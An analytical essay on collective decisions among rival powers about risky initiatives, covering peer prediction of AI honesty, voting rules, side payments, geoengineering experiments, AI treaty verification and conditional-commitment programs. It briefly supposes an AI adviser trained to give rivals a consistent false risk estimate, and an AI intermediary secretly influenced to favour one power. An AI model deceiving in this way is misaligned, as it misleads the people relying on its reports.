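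If a power relies on an AI system for its estimate, its rivals also need to know whether the system answers honestly. Computer scientists have begun to apply peer prediction to language models, which compares a model's answers with those of other models and needs no answer key. They used models with at most seven billion parameters to assess larger ones. When the assessed model was much more capable than its assessor, peer prediction identified honesty better than having the assessor grade the answers directly. A power with weaker AI might therefore be able to check a stronger rival's adviser.

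This advantage is likely to shrink if the models make the same mistakes, as those tested by Kohli and by Li and Hai often did. Comparing such models with each other could reward a shared error and penalise the one model that avoided it.

An AI adviser is easier to cross-examine than a minister. Its owner could let rivals repeatedly question fresh copies that have no memory of earlier answers, and check whether the probabilities they give are consistent. If a system gives a 12% chance of disaster in one answer and a 95% chance of no disaster in another, at least one answer is wrong. But an owner could train a system to give the same false estimate every time, and rivals would need proof that the copy they questioned was the one the owner used.

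### Evidence that rivals can check

Powers don't have to trust a report if they can check the evidence behind it. Suppose a power that wants the initiative has tested it and found a risk of 2, 4, 6, 10 or 12%, and its rivals consider each result equally likely. It can publish the result or keep silent, but it can't forge one. If the rivals inferred nothing from silence, they would assume the average, 6.8%. A power with a result of 2, 4 or 6% would therefore publish. The rivals would then take silence to mean 10 or 12%, an average of 11%, so a power with 10% would publish too. Only a power with 12% would gain nothing by publishing, and its rivals could infer that result from its silence.

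Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on everyone knowing that the power ran the test. If there is a 50% chance that it never did, others would infer a risk of only 8% from its silence, and a power that found 10 or 12% can stay silent and pass for one with nothing to report. The powers could prevent this by agreeing on the tests beforehand and announcing when each one takes place. Agreeing on a list of tests would also stop a power from running many and publishing only the favourable results.

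Rivals can repeat some of the tests to discourage forgery. If they rerun a random tenth of the published results and can recognise a false one, a power that has falsified twenty of them has a 12% chance of escaping detection. For AI systems, this requires access to the same version of the model, which its owner may refuse for commercial or military reasons.

Even complete test results don't settle how likely a disaster is. Two powers can accept every result and still report risks of 2% and 12%, and nobody can prove that either is lying. The powers could reduce the opportunity to lie by agreeing in advance to halt the initiative if it fails a specified test. They would then argue about the test before anyone knew the result, when it is harder to tell which standard would favour whom.

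## When the powers disagree about values

Two powers with identical test results can still disagree about an initiative, because one will accept a risk that the other won't. To outsiders, and sometimes to the powers themselves, this looks like a dispute about how large the risk is. Outsiders or the powers can tell the two kinds of dispute apart by asking each power for its estimate of the chance of disaster and the highest chance it would accept.

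The highest acceptable chance depends on c, the ratio of harm to gain. A power should go ahead if its estimate q of the chance of disaster satisfies

q < 1 / (1 + c)

A power that accepts a 5% chance therefore treats a disaster as 19 times as bad as success is good.

| Power | Estimated chance of disaster | Highest chance it would accept | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | Go ahead |
| B | 10% | 5% | Refuse |
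| C | 2% | 1% | Refuse |
| D | 10% | 20% | Go ahead |

A and D appear to be allies, as do B and C. Suppose the four powers pool their evidence and settle on an estimate of 6%. A then changes sides, because it had disagreed with B only about the facts. Only D still wants to go ahead, because it disagrees with the others about values. A's low estimate had hidden that disagreement by putting A on D's side.

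A power may disguise a disagreement about values as a disagreement about estimates. By saying "We think this is unsafe", it appeals to a goal that everyone shares. If it said "this would help you more than us", the others might outvote it or bargain over its consent. Conversely, a power with secret evidence of danger may claim to object on principle so that it can refuse without revealing its source.

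The powers could make both disguises harder by stating the highest chance of disaster they would accept before anyone has assessed the initiative, and by applying the same limits to other projects. A government that claims to accept no more than 1% should have trouble explaining why its own programme runs a risk of 3%. Bets of the kind Critch and Russell describe also help. A power that really expects no disaster should be willing to promise generous compensation if a specified warning sign appears. If it refuses, it may be less confident than it claims, or may not expect to be able to pay.

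### Why better evidence is not enough

Suppose an initiative's value to each of the five powers is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Each power acts if it expects to gain. The table compares this with the ordinary five-power case, in which the initiative is worth −1 to all five.

| Standard deviation of errors | Someone acts, same values | Someone acts, different values |
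|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 74.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 64.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 57.8% |

Perfect evidence eliminates the danger only when the powers want the same thing. If their values differ, there is still a 57.8% chance that at least one of them really would gain from the initiative and goes ahead. The Bayesian correction is also no longer justified, because the others' restraint shows only that the initiative is bad for them.

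A majority vote still does well here. With perfect evidence, most of the powers would gain from the initiative only 3.1% of the time. But that result depends on gains and losses being similar in size, because a vote counts how many powers gain, not how much each gains or loses.

### Two votes that go wrong

Suppose all five powers agree on the facts about two initiatives. A sunshade in space would make the climate slightly better for three powers and ruin the harvests of the other two. A shared medical AI would greatly benefit four and hurt the fifth, which exports drugs.

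| | Sunshade | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to each power | +1 to three, −5 to two | +5 to four, −1 to one |
| Total | −7 | +19 |
| Majority vote | Approves | Approves |
| Consensus rule | Refuses | Refuses |
| Payment that would correct the mistake | Between 3 and 10, from the two losers | Between 1 and 20, from the four gainers |

Majority rule leads to the wrong decision about the sunshade, and consensus leads to the wrong decision about the medical AI. Side payments could correct both. Under majority rule, the two powers that the sunshade would hurt could pay the three supporters to drop it. Under consensus, the four powers that want the medical AI could compensate the drug exporter for its loss.

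The range of possible payments is wide, so the powers would have to bargain. John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no deal. When the parties can pay each other freely, this divides the total gain equally. For the medical AI, each of the four supporters would pay 1.2 to the exporter, and each of the five would be 3.8 better off. For the sunshade, each of the two victims would pay 3.6, each supporter would receive 2.4, and everyone would be 1.4 better off than if the sunshade went ahead.

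The sunshade deal is efficient, but it makes the victims pay for their own safety. If the sunshade had required consensus, the victims would have kept their harvests and paid nothing. The decision rule therefore determines who pays, so powers that expect to make such deals have a strong reason to fight over it.

Side payments also work only if the other powers can compensate a power for its loss. A government that expects the sunshade to cause a famine may refuse any payment. (Voluntary payments don't require a common scale for all five powers' gains and losses, as adding up the totals does, because each power only has to compare the deal with what it would get otherwise.) The payers also need something the recipients want. Powers with advanced AI might produce most of what they now buy from each other, so money could become much less useful. They might still want land, resources in space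 or a rival's restraint on another matter.

Paying for restraint can also reward threats. A power that has no use for the sunshade could pretend to want it and collect 2.4. Worse, a power could build a harmful technology just to be paid not to use it. The powers could refuse on principle to pay anyone who wouldn't have pursued the initiative without the prospect of payment, but they would have to know what that power would have done otherwise.

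### Moral trade and separate domains

Powers can also make trades based on their different moral concerns. Ord (2015) argues in *Moral Trade* that people with conflicting moral views can cooperate to reach an outcome that is better by each of their theories. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares strongly about whether people eat meat, and Paul, who cares strongly about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Greg gives 1% of his income to an anti-poverty charity, so each makes a small sacrifice for something he considers more important.

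Two powers could do the same with initiatives. Suppose one wants to create large numbers of conscious AI systems, the other wants to alter wild ecosystems, and each considers the other's project monstrous. Each values its own project at +3 and the other's at −10. If both go ahead, each ends up at −7. If each agrees to give up its project in return for the other doing so, both end up at zero. They can make this trade without persuading each other or agreeing on a common moral scale.

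But each would do better still, at +3, if it broke the deal while the other kept it, so each must be able to trust the other to comply. Each must also believe that the other wouldn't have given up its project anyway, since otherwise its own concession gains it nothing.

Another response is to let each power decide within its own domain. This suits questions such as whether AI systems may own property, which countries could answer differently without much harm to each other. It can't settle the level of sunlight or the release of an organism that spreads, because everyone shares the same outcome. A power that objects to cruelty wherever it occurs would still have to accept what its rivals do at home or offer them a moral trade.

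### When the keenest country sets the level

Some decisions about shared outcomes are about how much to do. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, modelled geoengineering this way. Countries have trouble limiting greenhouse gases because each wants the others to bear the cost, which economists call free riding. Releasing reflective particles is so cheap (Weitzman cites a rough estimate of eight billion dollars a year) that the country that wants the most cooling can provide it alone, and everyone else gets more than they want. Weitzman calls this opposite problem free driving.

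In his model, each country has a favourite level of cooling. It loses λ for every unit above that level and 1 − λ for every unit below, where λ is between zero and one. If too much cooling is worse than too little, λ is greater than one half.

Suppose that a share s of the voters want more cooling than the world now has. A small increase helps each of them by 1 − λ and hurts each of the others by λ, so it reduces the total loss only if

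s(1 − λ) > (1 − s)λ

This simplifies to s > λ. The best rule therefore requires a share λ of the votes to raise the level and a share 1 − λ to lower it. Weitzman suggests setting λ at three quarters, which treats too much cooling as three times as bad as too little. Raising the level would then take three quarters of the votes, and lowering it would take one quarter.

If five powers with equal votes want levels of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10, the rules compare as follows.

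| Rule | Level of cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each power acts freely | 10 | 21 |
| Simple majority | 4 | 6.5 |
| Three quarters to raise, one quarter to lower | 2 | 5 |
| Consensus to raise | 0 | 5.5 |

The three-quarters rule needs no side payments and resists lying about preferences, since it belongs to the family of rules that Moulin studied. It assumes that everyone has the same λ and differs only in the level they prefer. Weitzman calls this a very strong assumption, and it fails if too much cooling would inconvenience one country but starve another. His proposal also includes an executive body with the power to punish disobedience, and the five powers have no such body.

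The same logic applies to a yes-or-no initiative and shows how much the purpose of a vote matters. Let c be each loser's loss divided by each gainer's gain. Total losses exceed total gains when c is above 1.5 if exactly three of the five powers would gain, and when c is above 4 if exactly four would.

| What divides the powers | Four approvals beat three | Consensus beats four approvals |
|---|---|---|
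| Independent errors about a shared goal | c above 5.3 | c above 149 |
| Conflicting interests, with the facts known | c above 1.5 | c above 4 |

When the powers share a goal, each additional approval is evidence that the initiative is good for everybody, but when their interests conflict, it shows only that one more power would gain. Conflicting interests therefore justify strict rules at much lower stakes. Consensus is the right rule for the sunshade, where c is 5, while a single approval should be enough for the medical AI, where c is 0.2. No fixed requirement suits both, but the powers could agree to set different requirements for different types of initiative before they know which side they will be on.

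### Free driving in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's prediction with 144 students in Bologna. The students worked in pairs, with six pairs to a group. In each round, every pair received 150 tokens and could buy units of "production", the neutral name for cooling, at 4 tokens each. A pair lost 10 tokens for each unit of difference between the group's total and the total that pair preferred. Two pairs preferred a total of 2, two preferred 6 and two preferred 10. The group as a whole would have earned the most at 6.

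The average level was 9.8, almost exactly the 10 the model predicts. The two pairs that wanted the most cooling provided 86% of it and earned about 65% more than those that wanted the least. The group earned 82% of what it could have.

In other groups, members could also spend tokens to cancel each other's cooling. In theory, this should bring the level down to 6, but at great expense because the two sides work against each other. The level did average 5.97, but it varied so much between rounds that groups hit 6 only 4.4% of the time. It was zero or below in 23% of rounds and 15 or above in 16%. Groups earned only 34% of the maximum, about half of what theory predicted. The power to retaliate made every side poorer in this experiment. Even the pairs that wanted little cooling, whom it might seem to protect from unilateral action, earned less than half as much as they had without it.

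Side payments helped less than theory predicted. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, let participants in the same game make each other binding offers of money for producing a certain amount. Reducing the cooling from 10 to 6 would benefit each of the four pairs that wanted less by 40 tokens and cost each of the other two only 32, so a deal could leave every pair better off. But no single pair could profitably compensate both of the pairs that stood to lose, so at least two had to contribute.

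| Side payments | Average level in groups of six |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 |
| Any pair can make offers to any other | 9.5 |
| Simplified offers, with payments pooled | 8.2 |

Only the simplified version made a statistically significant difference. Participants made many offers, but often asked for too much or paid too little, and recipients sometimes turned down good ones. Even with simplified offers, payments took place in 28% of cases in groups of six and 48% in groups of two. The benefit seems to have come mainly from limiting participants to a few sensible offers.

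The pairs in these experiments couldn't talk to each other, whereas governments can and may negotiate for years, which should help. But the students knew exactly what everyone would gain and lose, could count on payment, and had no way to threaten anyone with a catastrophe. Neither experiment tested Weitzman's voting rule.

### When evidence helps the other side

Conflicting values can also make powers unwilling to investigate an initiative together. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) explains this with the example of Jane, who is considering a change that is equally likely to leave her 1 worse off or 6 better off. If the decision were hers alone, she would choose it without further evidence and expect to gain 2.5. If she could learn the outcome first, she would make the change only when it helped her, and her expected gain would rise to 3,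 so the information is worth 0.5 to her.

Now suppose that Jane and two others decide by majority vote. If the others would reject the change without evidence but side with her once they know the truth, the information is worth 3 to her, because it changes the result of the vote in her favor. If they would support the change either way, even when the change hurts her, the information is worth nothing to her. People should therefore want more joint research when they expect it to end a disagreement and less when they expect it to start one.

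Figueroa and colleagues tested this with 159 students at a Colombian university. Each student was in a group with two computer players and first stated how much they would pay for information if the group shared their interests. Later, the computer players' interests could differ, and the student had to choose whether to buy information at that price. Students were 42 percentage points more likely to buy it if the group would disagree without it, and 16 to 20 points less likely if the group would disagree after seeing it. Both effects appeared only among students whose own preferred choice could change with the information.

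The computer players voted predictably, so the experiment shows how people respond to conflicting interests when they know what the others want. Governments seldom know this so precisely, but they have the same incentive. A power that dislikes an initiative on principle has reason to block even a harmless trial if good results might persuade three of its rivals. It may also claim that the trial is unsafe, making a disagreement about values look like one about estimates.

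### Would AI leave only values to argue about?

Better AI advisers should make some disputes about risk easier to settle. They could compare all the evidence, find mistakes and show which assumption leads two governments to different figures. They would also make false claims about estimates harder to sustain. If every adviser the powers trust puts the risk near 2%, a government that still insists on 12% will have to explain why.

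Estimates may not converge fully, though, because some evidence will stay secret and each power may train its advisers on its own assumptions. But as the advice becomes more reliable, a larger share of the remaining disagreement will be about values.

Values are much less certain to converge. Many moral disputes rest partly on factual mistakes, which better advice could correct. AI could also help people notice when their principles contradict each other, and greater wealth might leave powers with less to fight over. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, but argues that people could still reach one by aiming for it. Similarly, very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

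Aiming for the best future requires a demanding kind of agreement. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill asks whether future decision-makers will avoid all major moral mistakes and have the motivation and ability to do good. People could agree on a mistaken view, or accept the right one and still put their own interests first.

The case against convergence holds whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, as realists believe, the truth may be so strange that it motivates hardly anyone. If there are none, people who start from different values have no obvious reason to reach the same ones, however carefully they reflect. Forethought therefore sees a more plausible route to a very good future in partial convergence combined with trade between groups that still disagree. A minority that cares strongly about doing good might get what it most wants by trading with others who care less about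 it. Forethought warns that threats could cancel or even reverse the benefits of such trade.

The powers might also try to prevent convergence. A government that is sure of its values could train its AI systems to preserve them and never question them. If only one set of values survives because its supporters won, the resulting agreement is not evidence that those values are right.

The five powers need less agreement than a near-best future would require. A comment in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who hope that very different beings will eventually take over. Both groups want to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe, so they could support the same safety rules. But they might disagree profoundly about what should come next, and more research into the risks would not settle that dispute. Handing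 control to AI successors could also be irreversible.

### Whom restraint favours

If the powers can't agree, the usual advice is to hold back. The option value of waiting for better evidence is a neutral justification for this when they disagree about facts. But if they disagree about values, waiting helps only if it changes what somebody wants, and until then the opponents of acting get everything they asked for.

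Weitzman's rule openly leans this way, requiring three times as many votes to raise the level of cooling as to lower it. He justifies this by the greater danger of too much cooling, but acknowledges that the opposite could hold in some scenarios. Greenhouse gases also keep warming the world while countries hold back from geoengineering. Weitzman imagines Bangladesh facing floods from melting ice and India facing failing crops. A rule that favours doing nothing protects other countries' preferences at the expense of countries like these.

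A complete ban can even be worse than letting the keenest power decide. If five powers want cooling levels of 6, 8, 8, 10 and 10, and too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, the total loss is 6 when the keenest power decides and 10.5 under a ban.

Figueroa and colleagues raise a similar concern about democratic institutions. People often agree at first to reject a risky change, and may then vote against the research that could show whether it would work. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that independent researchers may have to produce that evidence instead. This is reasonable for a small, reversible trial, but it sets a dangerous precedent for an experiment that could itself cause a disaster.

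Powers that benefit from restraint could compensate those harmed by it. If other powers refuse to let Bangladesh cool the planet, for example, they could pay for its flood defences. Their willingness to pay would also be some evidence that they object to the risk and don't merely prefer things as they are.

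## Committing to a decision rule without a shared authority

Five well-meaning powers have good reason to agree to a majority vote, because a majority makes far fewer mistakes than any one of them. But once they have voted, the losing side knows that the rule has gone against its judgment, and without a shared authority, nothing stops a power on that side from acting anyway.

### Mistakes and breaches

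An honest majority that approves a harmful initiative has made a mistake, which better evidence would make less likely. In a breach, by contrast, a power goes ahead after the group has refused. The table shows how much harm breaches add in the five-power case.

| When a power breaks a majority's refusal | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative goes ahead | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
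| Never | 3.1% | 96.9% | +0.47 |
| When its evidence outweighs the others' votes | 3.8% | 98.3% | +0.47 |
| When its own estimate is above 1 | 12.8% | 99.4% | +0.43 |
| When its own estimate is above 0 | 57.8% | 99.99% | +0.21 |

In the second row, each power treats the vote as evidence. A power that loses 3–2 breaches the rule only if its own estimate is above 1.67, enough to outweigh the result, and one that loses 4–1 only if its estimate is above 3.34. These breaches are rare and do no harm on average. The danger comes from powers that trust their own judgment too much or want something different from the rest.

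Governments usually deter breaches by threatening to punish them later. If a government would gain 3 by breaking the rule but lose 9 when the others stopped cooperating, it should obey. But if breaking the rule has an 80% chance of putting it beyond punishment, the expected loss falls to 1.8, and breaking the rule becomes the better choice. An irreversible step can put a government beyond punishment by making it too strong to punish or by leaving nobody to punish it. Even if the others could still respond, they may see little point in a punishment that would hurt them too and couldn't undo the harm.

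In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an AI treaty whose members cannot halt one another's development. He expects reputation to be their main reason to comply, and notes that reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other.

The alternative is to stop a breach before it is complete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban large AI training runs and some AI research. As a last resort, the treaty lets a member use sabotage or military force against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. A single member may decide to do this on credible evidence, and the treaty's council reviews the decision afterwards.

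Enforcement is subject to the unilateralist's curse if each party can attack a suspected cheater on its own judgment. Suppose five powers have committed to a rule and one of them is innocent, but each of the other four has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is cheating. The chance that at least one of them attacks is 18.5%. Requiring at least three of the four to agree before any attack would cut that chance to 0.05%. This stricter rule would still stop 82% of real breaches if each power independently recognised 80% of them.

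### Fear of a less careful rival

A power may also break an agreement because it expects a rival to break it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two powers that can each deploy a very powerful AI system. The payoffs from deploying first and from coming second are

first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of a safe system, S is the share of that value that goes to the second power, π is the chance that the system is safe, D is the loss to each power if it isn't, and I is the cost of deploying the system. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position is better.

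Suppose that S is 0, π is 90%, D is 20, I is 1 and V is 2. Deploying first is worth −1.2 and coming second is worth −2, so each power would rather be first even though it expects to lose. If D doubles, the payoffs fall to −3.2 and −4, but the gap between them stays the same. The paper calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from a V of 1.11 to 3.33, and a larger D extends it upwards. (One proposition in the paper subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but the conclusion holds.)

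The result depends on what each power expects its rival to do, and the paper assumes that the rival will accelerate. Coming second yields −2 if the rival deploys, but if neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than −1.2. A power in the suicide region therefore would not want to deploy if it believed that its rival would hold back, so a credible promise to hold back would be enough to prevent the race. Above a V of 3.33, a promise is not enough, because deploying first is better even when the rival holds back.

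Distrust of a rival's safety standards makes the race worse. If each power thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, deploying first has an extra advantage of

D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

which is 2 in the example. This advantage grows with D, so the powers that most fear a catastrophe have the most reason to hurry.

The paper claims that this formalises the unilateralist's curse, but the two powers it describes have fixed beliefs and make no random errors. They could agree on every number and still race, so pooling their evidence, which removes the curse, would not stop them.

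Suppose five equally careful powers each estimate how much safer their own system is than the others', with independent and unbiased errors. The highest estimate will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too high. So one power will usually believe it has a clear lead in safety, and that power will be the most eager to deploy first.

Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to be first. If the second power gets 40% of V, neither gains by being first until V reaches 5.56, which in this example is also the value at which deployment begins to benefit the two powers together. Monitoring also helps if it shows that the rival is far from finishing. But a power that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system, so the paper recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

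### What the powers would have to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale AI work. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. The other three are security features inside AI chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around these three until there is much more research and testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that most methods need years of work, but that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they had the political will.

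The powers would first have to know who has the capability. Frontier AI development takes thousands of specialised chips made by only a few companies, so governments can track new chips and search for old ones, but they have not yet tried a worldwide count under any treaty. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

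Such a count would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 16 chips to train today would take less than one in three years. Research needs even less hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Governments can therefore list the powers able to take an initiative that needs a vast data centre, but not everyone who might find a way to do it with less hardware.

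The powers would also need to know that each vote or estimate reflected its sender's own judgment. A digital signature can already prove which government sent a vote, but not that the government formed its own opinion. If the estimate came from an AI adviser, rivals could rerun the declared model on computers that both sides trust and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues list building such computers as an open problem.

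A chip could also certify which program it had run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant current example, because its protected area is on the AI chip itself, but judges that the technique needs more research before governments can rely on it. None of these methods would reveal that somebody had bribed or threatened a government. The powers would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence services to discover that.

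Checking that the powers applied the rule correctly is easy if the rule is a simple vote, because each power can publish a signed vote for everyone to count. It is much harder if the rule depends on whether an AI system is safe. Inspectors under a 1987 nuclear treaty could use physical measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens. Rival powers may be able to prove that a system passed an agreed test without knowing whether the test measures the danger.

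The hardest task is confirming that nobody is acting outside the rule, which means checking declared data centres and looking for undeclared ones. Research on the declared ones is moving quickly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip to check what the chip is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record all data entering or leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. Both are early research, and no treaty has relied on either.

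Resident inspectors are closer to being ready for use. American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher and colleagues propose placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk AI organisations. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could test the idea on a smaller scale. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and letting in a rival government's auditors would be a much bigger step.

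The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site. But the treaty's council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and the council's initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand such an inspection and the suspected country has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

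Inspectors must also detect a secret project before it is finished. If they have a 10% chance of discovering one each month, they will discover 72% of year-long projects but only 34% of four-month projects. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

### Programs that obey only if the others do

Powers that can verify one another's systems could make their promises conditional. Suppose each of the five powers has a project worth 3 to itself and −1 to each of the others. Every project loses the vote 4–1, and each power has to decide whether to obey the result.

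| What the other four do | This power obeys | This power breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All obey | 0 | +3 |
| All break the rule | −4 | −1 |

Each of the five does 3 better by breaking the rule, whatever the others do, so they all break it and end up at −1, although they would all prefer zero.

Now suppose each power puts its project under the control of a computer program that its rivals can read. The program obeys the vote if it can confirm that the other four programs will do the same, and otherwise it carries out its owner's project. A power that installs a disobedient program then causes the other four to disobey and gets −1 instead of zero, so obedience is now an equilibrium. The programs check one another before anyone acts, so the threat doesn't depend on punishing a power after it has taken an irreversible step.

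Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. In his version, each program compares the other's text with its own and cooperates if the two are identical. This avoids an endless loop in which each program waits for the other's decision. The method is simple but fragile, since even a harmless difference in wording prevents cooperation.

Later designs base cooperation on what the other program does. In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues described programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Despite the apparent circularity, two such programs cooperate, even if their texts differ, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that when a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate.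 If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, there is therefore a proof for both programs to find.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, so both cooperate. A program that always defects rarely benefits, because Oesterheld's program usually copies its defection.

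All of these designs assume that the powers can read the code. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can yet translate into a set of rules. The powers can check that two copies are identical, but they can't prove how either will behave. They could avoid this problem by leaving the decision to a short conventional program that counts the votes and unlocks the project only if the vote passes.

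The program must also control the project. A government may be able to use its staff and other computers to carry out the project without the program, so the promise is only as reliable as the checks on chips, data centres and people. The powers would also have to inspect every replacement, because a government that trains a better system next year may give it different instructions.

The checks don't have to be perfect. In the example, a power that tries to pass off a disobedient program as obedient gets 3 if the others miss it and −1 if they notice, so it does better by obeying as long as they catch more than three quarters of such attempts. If the project is worth 3.8 to its owner, they have to catch more than 95%. If it is worth more than 4, no inspection is good enough, because the owner would rather have everyone break the rule than obey it.

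False alarms are a problem too. Each of the five programs checks the other four, which makes twenty checks. If each check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting disobedience, there is an 18% chance that at least one program will carry out its project even though no one disobeyed. The powers could reduce this risk by requiring a second inspection before a program retaliates.

Conditional commitment can hold the powers to a rule, but they would also have to negotiate that rule in advance. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure on its own, so there are usually many equilibria. If two powers write programs that obey a majority and the other three write programs that require four approvals, each group's programs may treat the other's as disobedient.

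### An AI intermediary

The powers could instead let one AI system carry out their choices. It would only need to coordinate what the powers do, whereas an AI decider would need to judge which initiatives are good. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) analyses intermediaries of this kind and shows that much depends on whether they can punish a player who opts out.

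In the example, an intermediary that can't punish doesn't help. A power that opted out would gain 3 while the other four kept obeying, so all five would opt out. If the intermediary can turn the other four against a power that opts out, that power gets −1, so the powers have reason to stay.

But the stronger intermediary can also support unfair outcomes. It could let one power carry out its project every time and hold back the rest. The favoured power would get 3 and the others −1 each, which is no worse than they could get by leaving. An intermediary that one power had secretly influenced could maintain this arrangement without giving anyone a reason to opt out.

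Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg work out when even the strongest intermediary can support only one outcome. Roughly, that outcome must have the highest total payoff, and each player must be able to secure its own share by doing its part, whatever the others do. The example fails this test because an obedient power loses 1 for every rival that disobeys. If each power that broke the rule had to pay 1 to each of the others, an obedient power would always get zero and the example would pass. But somebody would have to collect those payments, and no payment can make up for a catastrophe that kills the recipients.

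The theory also assumes that the intermediary can carry out any punishment, even one that badly hurts the powers imposing it. Governments might not give an AI system that much control, and without it the threat of punishment may not be credible.

### New members, amendments and withdrawal

The number of capable powers may change after the treaty takes effect. If a sixth power appears and acts on its own estimate while the original five vote, the harmful initiative goes ahead 18.5% of the time. If it joins, the members have to decide how many of the six must approve. Requiring four approvals lets through 0.7% of harmful initiatives and 94.5% of good ones, while requiring three lets through 5.5% of harmful initiatives and 99.3% of good ones. A treaty that sets this number in advance avoids an argument over it when everyone already knows how the newcomer would vote.

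A power that is far ahead may see little reason to join. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to it, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the power has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, racing is worth 0.96 and the power should join. If the chance of catastrophe is only 10%, racing is worth 1.08 and the others have to offer the power something extra to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly finds that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still gain by joining, and that a rival could offer concessions if it would not gain otherwise.

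Under the draft treaty, the council can amend the text by consensus, while other members can only make recommendations. This allows quick changes as the technology develops, but most countries would have to accept future obligations they can't vote on.

The terms for withdrawing from a commitment matter as much as the rule itself, because they give members a legal way out. Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that they mostly set terms for a single country to leave, but not conditions for ending the whole agreement. Several allow a member to leave if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

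Scher and colleagues would require a country to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing from the agreement. It would have to surrender or disable its large AI chip clusters, and the remaining members could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms protect the remaining members, but they may deter countries from signing, and a member that finds them unbearable may prefer cheating to withdrawing.

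Finke recommends only four months' notice, because members may need to respond quickly if an outsider starts building a frontier data centre. He also proposes that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. If the members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the limits for two years or end them.

Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's AI chip clusters. A country would then gain little by leaving the agreement. But the switches add another irreversible step that one government can take alone, and the more suspicious government could take it by mistake.

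### One capable power outside

If four powers follow a majority vote and the fifth acts on its own estimate, the harmful initiative goes ahead 17.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% if all five act on their own estimates. When the powers share a goal, the four should therefore keep to their rule even though the fifth doesn't.

They should also give the outsider their evidence where that is safe. If the outsider shares their goal, and both it and the members base their decisions on the evidence of all five, the risk falls to 1.3%. Punishing the outsider by excluding it from scientific exchanges could make everyone less safe.

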